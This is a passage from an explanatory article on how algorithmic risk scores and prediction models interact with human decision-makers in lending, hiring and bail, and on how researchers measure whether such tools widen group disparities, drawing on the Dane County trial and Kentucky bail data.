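The minority applicant with a true risk of 0.45 meets the cut-off for white applicants but not the one for minority applicants, which the officer's penalty effectively lowers to 0.4. Under the old software, this applicant often got the loan anyway because of a lucky error, which Khan calls being "saved by randomness". The new model rarely makes errors large enough for this to happen, so the penalty nearly always decides the case. For applicants at 0.3 and 0.6, greater accuracy instead makes the penalty less likely to matter. They are so far from both cut-offs that it could change the outcome only if the prediction was badly wrong, which is now rare.

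Khan proves that for applicants whose true risk is between the two cut-offs, a more precise prediction never reduces the gap, whatever the size of the penalty. Outside that range, it can widen or narrow the gap. At a true risk of 0.38, for instance, the new model widens the gap from about 19 points to 34, but a perfect prediction would remove it, since 0.38 is below both cut-offs.

The total gap therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-offs. If 10% of the lender's applicants have a true risk of 0.45 and the rest are at 0.3 or 0.6, a better model reduces the average gap from 15.5 points to 8.9. If half of them are at 0.45, it increases the gap from 17.4 points to 35.3. The gap stays the same when the share at 0.45 is about 21%. If applicants were spread evenly over a wide range of risks, the increases and decreases would cancel out, and a better model would hardly change the average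 gap. In Khan's calculations, the total gap rises when most applicants are close to the cut-off and can fall when most are far away. A better model may therefore be less of a concern for a lender that rejects only very risky people than for one whose cut-off is in the middle of its applicants' range of risks.

The baseline in this model is the same loan officers using the old software. The new software's predictions would produce no gap between equally risky applicants if they were applied automatically with one cut-off. So if the gap grows after the change, an auditor who blames the new software and has it retrained will not reduce the gap. Khan suggests reducing the officers' discretion instead.

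This result is compatible with Cowgill's argument that noisy human decisions help a model learn to be less biased, although the two seem to conflict. The same randomness that gives the engineer useful training data also protects some of the people whom a biased officer would otherwise refuse. However, Cowgill compares people with a model that replaces them, while Khan's officers still make the final decision.

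Khan's weakest assumption is that the penalty stays at 0.1 after the model improves. Khan defends this for the short run on the grounds that officers often don't know how the software works or how accurate it is, decide quickly, and get little feedback. The assumption is harder to defend over several years, at least if the penalty comes from a mistaken belief about minority applicants, because better information ought to correct that belief. If the penalty comes from dislike, it could last indefinitely, because there is no belief to correct.

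### Advice that can't correct a belief

Whether advice corrects a belief depends on the information it contains. In the model of Gillis and colleagues, a prediction that ignores group membership does not change a person's exaggerated belief about two groups.

Suppose a manager has to estimate applicants' scores on a work test. The manager believes that group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, but the true averages are 58 and 56, so the believed gap is 10 and the true gap is 2. Individual scores vary around their group's average with a variance of 100. The manager's uncertainty about each group's average has a variance of 4. The training data contain 100 past applicants, 50 from each group.

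A group-aware model outputs each group's average in the data. An average of 50 scores has a variance of 2 (100 ÷ 50), half that of the manager's own belief, so a manager who combines the two correctly gives the data twice as much weight as that belief. The estimates become 58.7 for group A and 54.0 for group B on average, an expected gap of 4.67. With 1,000 past applicants, the data would get about 95% of the weight, and the expected gap would be 2.4.

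A group-blind model outputs only the overall average, which is 57 where the manager expected 55. The manager learns that applicants are better than expected, but not which group accounts for the difference. The manager is equally unsure about both groups, and so raises both estimates by 1.3 points, to 61.3 and 51.3. The gap is still 10, and more data wouldn't reduce it, because the overall average doesn't show the difference between the groups.

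| | No model | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's output | – | 0 | 2 |
| Gap in the manager's estimates | 10 | 10 | 4.67 |

The blind model leaves the manager's gap unchanged here, although it would do better than the other model if the two were tested alone. The claim that blindness widens the gap needs a further assumption.

Gillis and colleagues find that excluding group information can increase disparities in some settings, and a small change to the example shows one way that could happen. Suppose the manager is certain that group A averages 60 and believes that group B averages 50, with a variance of 8. The true averages are 52 and 50, so the manager is right about group B but overestimates group A by 8 points. A blind model reports an overall average of 51 instead of the expected 55. Because the manager is certain about group A, they revise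 only the estimate for group B, lowering it by 5.3 points to 44.7. The manager's gap widens from 10 to 15.3, and group B is now underestimated even though its original estimate was correct. A group-aware model would have reported 50 for group B, so the manager would not have changed that estimate.

To test the idea on people, Gillis and colleagues ran an online experiment, planned for 1,250 American adults, in which each participant guessed how well up to 12 strangers had done on a six-question maths test. For each test-taker, participants saw gender, age, whether the person had a four-year degree, and an average score from earlier test-takers. The average combined men and women for some participants and covered only people of the test-taker's gender for others. In some versions of both, it also took account of age, or of age and education. Accurate guesses earned more money, so participants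 had a reason to use the information.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that separate averages would raise guesses about women relative to guesses about men. In their latest summary, they say the experiment confirms that leaving protected characteristics out of the advice can have unintended consequences for fairness. The results are preliminary, and guessing a stranger's maths score for a small payment is very different from deciding whom to hire. The experiment is more useful as a check on whether ordinary people can respond to group-specific information roughly as the theory requires. In practice, people may ignore such information, read it as confirming a stereotype or, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn, pick up a new bias from the advice.

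### Advice that changes the cost of being wrong

Besides informing decision-makers, advice can change what happens to them if they make a mistake. When a released defendant commits a new crime and the newspaper reports it, a judge who went against the score's recommendation is in more trouble than one who followed it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add this fear to a standard model of decisions. Let $c_I$ be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who then offends or misses court. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost releases a defendant if the risk is at most

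$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If a mistaken detention counts as a loss of 1 and a mistaken release as a loss of 3, this threshold is 25%. Suppose the judge feels an extra loss of 1 for any mistake made against the recommendation. If the recommendation is detention, a mistaken release counts as 4 instead of 3, and the threshold falls to 20% (1 ÷ 5). If the recommendation is release, a mistaken detention counts as 2 instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 40% (2 ÷ 5). The judge will therefore follow either recommendation for a defendant they consider a 30% risk, even though that estimate already accounts for everything the recommendation reveals about the risk.

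This makes judges follow recommendations too often and disregard their own knowledge. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each have half of the relevant evidence. With losses again set at 1 and 3, a simple recommendation halves the expected loss, from 0.375 to 0.1875, for a judge who doesn't fear blame. For a judge too afraid to ever release anyone against advice, the expected loss is 0.219, so a sixth of the improvement is lost. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They suggest that the algorithm should give the more intimidating recommendation less often, and should sometimes give none when its prediction is uncertain.

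Field evidence suggests that recommendations work partly in this way. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) finds that recommendations changed Kentucky judges' bail decisions independently of the risk predictions behind them. The pattern is consistent with the recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model does not include groups, but it has implications for gaps between them. If a score wrongly recommends detention more often for group B, judges who fear blame will correct fewer of those errors, so the gap in their decisions will move towards the gap in the score. This alone need not make the combined gap larger than both the judges' original gap and the score's. It could exceed both if judges expect a different amount of blame for each group.

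Suppose a lenient recommendation protects a judge who follows it, so that a mistaken release costs the judge less than 3. The judge expects the cost to fall to 2 for defendants from group A but only to 2.5 for defendants from group B, perhaps because local newspapers are harder on judges who release them. The threshold for release rises from 25% to 33.3% for group A and to 28.6% for group B. If risks in both groups range evenly from 0 to 100% and every defendant receives the lenient recommendation, which therefore contains no information, a gap of 4.8 points opens between the release rates. The judge doesn't dislike group B or believe that its members are more dangerous. The unequal responses in the first example, 18 points and 9, could arise in this way. Training judges to understand risk scores better might not remove the gap, since this judge already understands the score perfectly.

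### When a model reverses the bias in its data

A biased person at the end of the pipeline has often supplied the model's training data as well, but the model does not always reinforce that person's bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model can instead favour the group the person discriminated against, and that it does so more strongly the worse the discrimination was.

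Suppose all applicants for a job have identical CVs, but a recruiter can tell from an interview how likely each is to do well. In both group A and group B, a third of the applicants have an 80% chance of doing well, a third have 60% and a third have 40%. The recruiter hires people from group A if their chance is at least 60%, but requires 80% from group B. An engineer who can see only the CVs, the groups, the hiring decisions and the performance of the people hired could train three different models.

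| What the model predicts | Training cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance | People hired | 70% | 80% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and performing well | All applicants | 47% | 27% |

The true chance of good performance is 60% in both groups. The first model overestimates it for both, because only people who impressed the recruiter have a performance record. The overestimate is larger for group B, whose members had to impress the recruiter more, so the model favours them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The second and third models inherit the recruiter's bias. The invented company's model is the second kind because it predicts invitations. An engineer can easily build the third kind by accident, by recording missing outcomes as zeros.

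Rambachan and Roth name three conditions for bias reversal. Outcomes must be available only for the people selected. The decision-maker must apply a different standard to one group, as the recruiter does. The decision-maker must also see something useful that is missing from the data, such as the impression someone makes in an interview. Bias reversal also requires a fair measure of the outcome. If supervisors underrate members of group B after hiring them, the first model will learn that bias too.

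Their main example is police searches, where selection is a burden instead of a benefit. If officers search white pedestrians only when their behaviour looks very suspicious, but search Black pedestrians on slight suspicion, the searches of Black pedestrians will turn up contraband less often. A model trained on the results will predict a lower risk for Black pedestrians than if the officers had been unbiased. The two economists checked this with records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and trained new models on the rest. As the simulated bias increased, models that predicted contraband among the people searched put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models that predicted whether someone would be searched put more Black pedestrians in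 that half.

The reversed predictions are still unfair, because the first model in the table overestimates group B by 20 points and group A by 10. The reversal also works against groups that once received help. If the recruiter had hired everyone from group B to increase its numbers, their average performance would have been 60%, and the model would now prefer group A. Removing group membership from the inputs makes the outcome hard to predict. The reversal remains if the other inputs fully reveal the group, but if they reveal it only partly, the gap in predictions can move in either direction.

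Employers will not necessarily choose a model that reverses bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, a 2022 follow-up to Rambachan and Roth's work, compares how firms fare with models that reverse prejudice and models that pass it on. Firms with only mildly prejudiced training data do better on average with a model that reverses the prejudice. Firms with highly prejudiced data do better over time with one that passes it on, so those that discriminated most in the past have the least commercial reason to choose reversal.

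A model that reverses bias may not help if the same recruiter still makes the final decision. In the example, the recruiter alone hires 67% of group A and 33% of group B, a gap of 33 points. Suppose the company uses the first model to recommend everyone with a predicted chance above 65%. The model recommends every applicant in both groups, so it produces no gap on its own. If the recruiter trusts these recommendations for group A but still requires 80% from group B, the company will hire all of group A and 33% of group B, doubling the gap to 67 points.

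## How can outcomes with and without automation be compared?

To learn whether a system widened a gap, we have to compare the decisions people receive with it to the decisions the same people would have received without it. The effect on the gap is

$$\theta = \big(\bar D_A(1) - \bar D_B(1)\big) - \big(\bar D_A(0) - \bar D_B(0)\big)$$

where $\bar D_A(1)$ is the share of group A that gets a certain decision with the system, $\bar D_A(0)$ is the share that would get it without the system, and the other two terms are the same shares for group B. If group A has the higher rate, a positive $\theta$ means that the system amplified the gap relative to the human process. Each person receives only one of the two decisions, so nobody can observe all four terms for the same people. Every research design is a way of estimating the missing ones.

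### Points or ratios

Whether automation appears to widen or narrow a disparity can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose a lender's new system cuts the denial rate from 20% to 6% in group B and from 10% to 2% in group A. The gap between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, but group B's denial rate rises from twice group A's to three times group A's.

| Measure | Without the system | With the system | Gap |
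|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in denial rates | 10 points | 4 points | Narrower |
| Denial rate, B divided by A | 2 | 3 | Wider |
| Approval rate, B divided by A | 0.89 | 0.96 | Narrower |
| Odds of denial, B divided by A | 2.25 | 3.13 | Wider |

The percentage-point difference in denial rates shows how many more people are denied in one group than in another of the same size. With 1,000 applicants in each group, group B had 100 more denials than group A before automation and has 40 more with it. The ratio of denial rates shows how denials are split between the groups. Group B made up two-thirds of rejected applicants before automation and makes up three-quarters with it. Both measures matter, but a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can pick whichever supports the conclusion they want. It is safer to choose the measure in advance and publish each group's denial rate before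 and with automation, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

Researchers also have to decide which gap to compare. They can measure the gap among all applicants from a record of decisions alone, but to measure an unwarranted disparity they also need outcomes, which they often can't observe because of the decisions made.

### Randomising access to the advice

The most direct method is to randomly assign which cases come with algorithmic advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

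The two halves should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so the gap in the odd-numbered cases shows what the gap in the even-numbered cases would have been without the printout. A person still makes every decision, so an organisation can run such a trial even where the law forbids automatic decisions. The trial measures the effect of showing people the printout's advice, but it doesn't directly measure what would happen if the advice replaced them.

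### Before and after

Most organisations introduce a system for everyone at once, which leaves only a comparison over time. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

$$\hat\theta = \big(\bar D_{A,\text{after}} - \bar D_{B,\text{after}}\big) - \big(\bar D_{A,\text{before}} - \bar D_{B,\text{before}}\big)$$

The change in the gap after a model is introduced equals the model's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. In the invented hiring company, the gap rose from 8 points in the recruiters' last year without a model to 10 points in the first year with one, so the estimated effect is 2 points. But the gap had been falling by an average of 2 points a year. If it would otherwise have fallen to 6, the model added 4 points. A similar company that never bought a model could help researchers estimate what would have happened without one. If its gap fell by 2 points over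 the same year, the difference between that fall and the first company's 2-point rise gives an effect of 4 points. Researchers can make the same comparison within one organisation when a tool reaches some offices earlier than others.

Whether the parallel-trends assumption holds also depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose an economic boom halves two groups' denial rates, from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%, in the year a lender installs new software that has no effect. A difference-in-differences estimate in percentage points would wrongly attribute a 5-point narrowing of the gap to the software, while an estimate using ratios would correctly show no change. If the boom had instead lowered both rates by 5 points, the estimate using ratios would have been wrong, because the ratio would have risen from 2 to 3.

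Other reforms often arrive at the same time as a tool. Ten months before Dane County introduced its score, a new rule required most people in custody to have a first hearing within 48 hours of arrest. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, warn that the rule's effect could be confused with the score's. The rule applied to both halves of the trial, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it could easily distort a comparison of the years before and after the score was introduced. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, estimated the effects of policy changes related to the same tool in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. A result for such a package may be weak evidence about the score itself. Imai and colleagues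 describe Dane County's trial as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Earlier field studies, including those from Kentucky and Virginia, used observational data.

### On either side of a cut-off

If a recommendation changes at a certain score, people just above and just below that score are nearly alike except for the recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends detention for scores of 60 or higher. At a score of 59, judges release 70% of group A and 68% of group B. At a score of 60, they release 60% of group A and 48% of group B. The recommendation to detain has reduced the release rate by 10 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B, widening the gap between the groups from 2 points to 12.

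This result applies only to people near the cut-off. Judges might respond differently to the same recommendation at a score of 90, where they would probably have detained most people anyway. The comparison also can't measure the effect of seeing a score, because judges see one on both sides of the cut-off.

The design fails if someone can adjust the scores. A clerk who feels sorry for a defendant might record a 60 as a 59, and might do this more often for one group. An unusually large number of cases just below the cut-off is a warning sign. The design also fails if something else changes at 60, such as a requirement for electronic monitoring, because the jump in decisions then combines two effects.

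### Running the model on past cases

An analyst can also apply a model to old records and count whom it would have selected. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, this gives the raw gap for the model acting alone, but not for people making decisions with its help.

Selective labels make the model's unwarranted disparity harder to measure. Testing the model only on released defendants can produce a false result, because judges chose whom to release. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants who would stay out of trouble if released, and the model recommends releasing 80 of them in each group. Judges release all 100 in group A. In group B, they release 76 of the 80 the model recommended but only 4 of the other 20. Among released defendants who stayed out of trouble, the model recommended release for 80% in group A and 95% in group B. It seems to favour group B by 15 percentage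 points, although it treats the groups identically.

### Extrapolating across judges

*Measuring racial discrimination in algorithms*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, addresses this problem by using differences between judges. New York City assigns defendants to bail judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge releases everybody, but the way misconduct rates vary with judges' release rates can suggest what that rate would be.

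In an invented example, judges who release 60% of Black defendants see misconduct from 22% of those they release, and judges who release 80% see it from 26%. A straight line through these points reaches 30% at a release rate of 100%, so about 30% of all Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The economists then do the same for the share of released defendants who both committed misconduct and had been recommended for release by the algorithm. If this share is 10% for the stricter judges and 11% for the more lenient ones, the line reaches 12% at a release rate of 100%.

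If the algorithm recommends release for 68% of Black defendants, that includes 40% of those who would commit misconduct (12 ÷ 30) and 80% of those who would not (56 ÷ 70). Suppose the same steps for white defendants give a misconduct rate of 25% and the figures in the table.

| Share recommended for release | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
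| Those who would not | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

As in the hiring example, the unwarranted disparity is the average of the last two gaps, weighted by how many defendants are in each row:

$$\Delta = \bar\mu \times 20 + (1-\bar\mu) \times 4$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the misconduct rate for both groups together. If the groups are the same size, $\bar\mu$ is 27.5% and the unwarranted disparity is 8.4 points. The remaining 1.6 points of the raw gap come from the groups' different misconduct rates.

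The method doesn't require knowing how any particular detained defendant would have behaved. It also allows judges to disagree about who is risky, so a strict judge may release someone whom a lenient judge would detain. But the estimate depends on how well the line matches the true relationship. If that relationship curves upwards and 34% of Black defendants would commit misconduct instead of 30%, the unwarranted disparity in this example is 6.7 points. The estimate is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to be extended as far.

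The economists set their algorithm to release 73% of defendants, the average rate in New York City. At that rate, the unwarranted disparity of 8 points made up 77% of the raw gap in recommendations. The disparity grew when they made the algorithm more lenient. It came mainly from defendants who would have committed misconduct, whom the algorithm was more likely to recommend releasing if they were white. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool, had a similar disparity.

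### Comparing errors that nobody can see

A randomised trial is another way around selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their work on Dane County, count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no deposit, to someone who is then arrested again. Or a judge can demand cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Only the first kind of mistake appears in the records.

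But we can still work out how the score changes the share of people who receive cash bail unnecessarily. The trial randomly selected which cases came with the score, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both halves. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is the correct decision, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. If the share who correctly receive a signature bond is 1 point higher with the score, the share who receive unnecessary cash bail must be 1 point lower.

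The counts that Imai and colleagues published from the trial's first year show this with real cases.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Unnecessary cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

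Total mistakes fell by a little under 2 points, although the number in each half is unknown. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a change of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for recorded characteristics, find no significant change either.

The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Lawyers on both sides had access to the printout, so a defence lawyer could have frightened a client into behaving by telling them about a high score. This effect seems unlikely to have mattered much.

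The trial gives a range instead of a single figure for the model-alone system. The score and the judge can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge gave a signature bond when the score recommended cash bail. The records show which was right in those cases. In another 89, the judge required cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows which was right.

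Suppose that 50 of the 195 people were arrested again. The judge was wrong about those 50 and the score about the other 145, so the score made 95 more mistakes than the judge in these cases. Adding the 89 unknown cases would reduce that difference to 6 if the score was right in all of them and raise it to 184 if it was wrong in all of them. The score's error rate would therefore be between 0.6 and 19.5 percentage points higher than the judge's, so the judge would be more accurate whatever the 89 people would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining information from both halves of the trial. The same method works for any model that an analyst can run on the old cases, including one that didn't exist at the time.

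A weakness of their definition of a mistake is that it treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis distinguishes between people whom cash bail would keep from being arrested again and people whom it would not, but it relies on the stronger assumption that the records contain everything relevant the judge knew. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

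### What happened in Dane County

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The score uses nine factors from a person's criminal history, plus age. It does not use race or gender. The published analyses by Imai and Ben-Michael and their colleagues cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the trial's first year.

Judges did respond to the score. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see the score and 24.5% when they could. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because seeing the score made judges harsher in some cases and more lenient in others.

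Imai and colleagues' counts also give the rate of cash bail by race.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white arrestees | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White arrestees | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |

The gap shrank by two-thirds, but this is weak evidence that the score narrowed it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a narrowing of 10.5 points to a widening of 5.2. Much of the change came from a small number of non-white women. Among them, 17 of 81 got cash bail without the score and 6 of 73 got it with the score. Among men, the gap narrowed only from 4.5 points to 3.3.

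Imai and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to offend under each possible decision, to compare people with similar potential outcomes. They found that the score had no significant effect on racial fairness among men, and they had too few women to test the same effect among them. The score appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women by making judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. In the raw counts, men's cash bail rate was 5.5 percentage points higher than women's without the score and 12 points higher with it.

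Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' errors for white or non-white arrestees. Using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, both overall and for non-white arrestees. The total error rate for non-white arrestees would also have been significantly higher than the judge's, while the result for white arrestees was unclear. This suggests that full automation could have hurt non-white arrestees more, but a clear result for one group and an unclear one for the other don't prove that the effect differed between them. The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in every group they examined.

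*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) reports that, across the whole trial, decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. New arrests, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

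Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect on arrests and missed hearings. The score didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. Neither explains the result on race, because a score that predicts badly can still change who has to pay bail, even if bail deters no one.

Some of the fairness measures in the trial's interim report were also poorly suited to finding such a change. Greiner and colleagues calculated false positive rates by treating, for example, a score of 4 or more as a prediction that the defendant would commit a crime, then checking who was arrested. They compared these rates between cases with and without the printout. But staff calculated the score in both, so the printout could change the rates only by changing who was arrested. If bail made no difference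 to Black defendants' behaviour, a judge could have started demanding cash bail from many more of them without affecting the rates.

The county decided to end randomization before the final results were available. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), it planned to print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, which left any later study without a comparison group.

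### How many cases are enough?

"No significant change" can mean that a tool has no effect or that a trial was too small to find one. A rough formula for the smallest change in one group's rate that a trial can reliably detect is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the rate without the tool and $n$ is the number of people from the group in each half of the trial. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

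Suppose a trial has 4,681 cases, split evenly between decisions made with the tool and without it. If a minority group accounts for 4% of the cases, that is 187 people, or about 94 on each side. If 30% of the group would get a certain decision without the tool, the trial can reliably detect only a change of about 19 percentage points or more. An increase from 30% to 40% would probably look like no effect.

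Changes in a gap between groups are harder to detect than changes in an overall rate, because the errors in both groups' rates add up. With two groups of equal size, detecting a change in the gap takes four times as many cases as detecting an equal change in the overall rate. With Dane County's first 1,891 cases, the trial could reliably detect a change of about 11 points in the racial gap in cash bail. The gap was only 3.9 points without the score, so the trial would probably have missed the change even if the score had eliminated the gap. Detecting a 4-point change would take about 15,000 cases.

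The interim report covers 2,262 arrests from 12 of the trial's 30 months. If arrests continued at that pace, the full trial covered around 5,700, which would be enough to detect a change of 6 or 7 points. Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the score "simply had no effect" is therefore too strong, at least for race. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not rule out one as big as the gaps that other researchers have found in bail decisions.

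Testing many measures doesn't solve the problem. For new crime alone, Greiner and colleagues ran 30 tests of false positives by race and gender, and four were statistically significant, one of them for race. If the score had no effect, one or two would be significant by chance on average. Greiner and colleagues sensibly declined to draw conclusions from the four significant results.

### When the comparison group changes too

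In a trial like Dane County's, the same judge decides cases with and without the score. After a few hundred printouts, the judge may learn what the score penalises and start penalising the same things in cases without it. Suppose the score widens the gap by 6 points when the judge can see it and, through habit, by 2 points when the judge cannot. The trial would measure only the 4-point difference, which understates the score's 6-point effect.

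Imai and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover by checking whether decisions depended on how many cases on the previous hearing date had included the score. They found no sign of it, but their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only an effect large enough to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also wasn't designed to detect habits that build up over months. Randomising whole courthouses instead of cases would prevent such spillovers, but a trial with ten courthouses has only ten independent units, regardless of the number of defendants.

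A limited number of interviews creates another spillover. If the invented company showed its recruiters scores for half of the applicants but still had only 720 interviews to give, an applicant with a high score could take the place of someone with no score. The results for applicants without scores would then no longer show what happens in a company without a model.

### Who enters, and through which office

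Even a perfect trial covers only the people who reach the point of randomisation. The Dane County trial left out people who were cited instead of arrested and people who paid a standard bail amount before their hearing. If a tool changes who reaches that point, the gap in outcomes among those who remain can be misleading.

Suppose that police arrest 1,000 people from each group every year, half of them low-risk and half high-risk. Judges release 90% of the low-risk people and 50% of the high-risk people, so both groups have a release rate of 70%. Police then start giving citations to 250 of the low-risk people in group B instead of arresting them. Judges still release the same share of people at each risk level, but group B's overall release rate falls to 63.3% because more of those still arrested are high-risk. This creates a gap of 6.7 points between the groups, even though nobody is worse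 off and 250 people have avoided arrest. Counting everyone the police stopped, instead of only those who reached a judge, would avoid mistaking this gap for harm to group B. The example is realistic, since Dane County was increasing its use of citations around the time of the trial.

Averages across offices can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a county has two courthouses that each handle 1,000 cases. Group A makes up 80% of defendants in the north and 20% in the south, and the rest are from group B. Both courthouses release half of each group. The county then introduces a score that recommends more releases. Northern judges follow it and release 70% of each group, while southern judges ignore it. Across the county, the release rate rises to 66% for group A and 54% for group B, a gap of 12 points, even though each courthouse still releases both groups at the same rate.

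A study that compared defendants only within each courthouse would find that the score had no effect on the gap, while one that compared them across the county would find amplification. The county-wide study answers the question about outcomes, because defendants in group B do face a wider gap than before. The within-courthouse study helps to find the cause, because it shows that the increase comes from differences between courthouses. To explain those differences, the county needs to find out why the southern judges ignore the score.

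## Have risk scores widened racial gaps in court decisions?

In Kentucky, as in the invented county, judges in different courts responded differently to the same advice. The state has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011 its legislature added a recommendation about what judges should do with the score. The March 2024 version of Albright's study finds that this advice helped white defendants about twice as much as Black defendants.

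### Kentucky's advice on bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge hears about the person and the alleged offence, then takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. Albright uses "lenient bail" to mean a decision not to require money. A defendant who cannot pay may have to wait in jail for trial. McKay describes a man who spent 83 days there before his trial after a Kentucky judge set his bail at $7,500 in 2018.

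From March 2011 to June 2013, officers calculated the score from 12 yes-or-no questions, with a maximum of 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From 8 June 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

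The legislature recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, who made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only about 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4.

Albright analysed 142,089 cases, comparing how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who were not covered by the new recommendation. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black and white defendants at low and moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. High-risk defendants showed no consistent racial gap in either period.

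The formula for unequal responses to advice can be applied to these figures. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants, and roughly 90.5% and 87.2% would have qualified for the recommendation. The predicted gap is

$$(31.2 - 29.8) + (0.905 \times 17.5 - 0.872 \times 9.4) \approx 9.0$$

percentage points, close to the 9.3 that Albright observed. If judges had responded to the advice by 17.5 points for both groups, the gap would have been only about 2 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the unequal response, and very little from the slightly smaller share of Black defendants who qualified.

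| Share receiving lenient bail | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 points |
| With the recommendation, as judges decided | about 47% | about 38% | 9.3 points |
| If the recommendation had decided every case | about 90.5% | about 87.2% | 3.3 points |

It is unclear whether the first row includes high-risk defendants. One of Albright's tables gives 31.0% as the earlier average for all defendants, and another gives the same figure for low- and moderate-risk defendants only. The figure is unlikely to be exact for both groups, because high-risk defendants received lenient bail less often. If the first row leaves out high-risk defendants, and judges gave lenient bail to about 16% of them, the earlier gap among all defendants was about 1.7 points, still far below 9.3.

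As in the example of the invented hiring company, the racial gap was larger when judges used the advice than it had been before, and larger than the advice alone would have produced.

However, the comparison with the advice alone depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, about 12.8% of Black defendants and 9.5% of white defendants would have faced harsher bail, a ratio of 1.35. The actual ratio was lower, about 1.17, because harsher bail remained common in both groups. Compared with the judges' earlier decisions, the gap grew on both measures, with the ratio rising from 1.02 to about 1.17.

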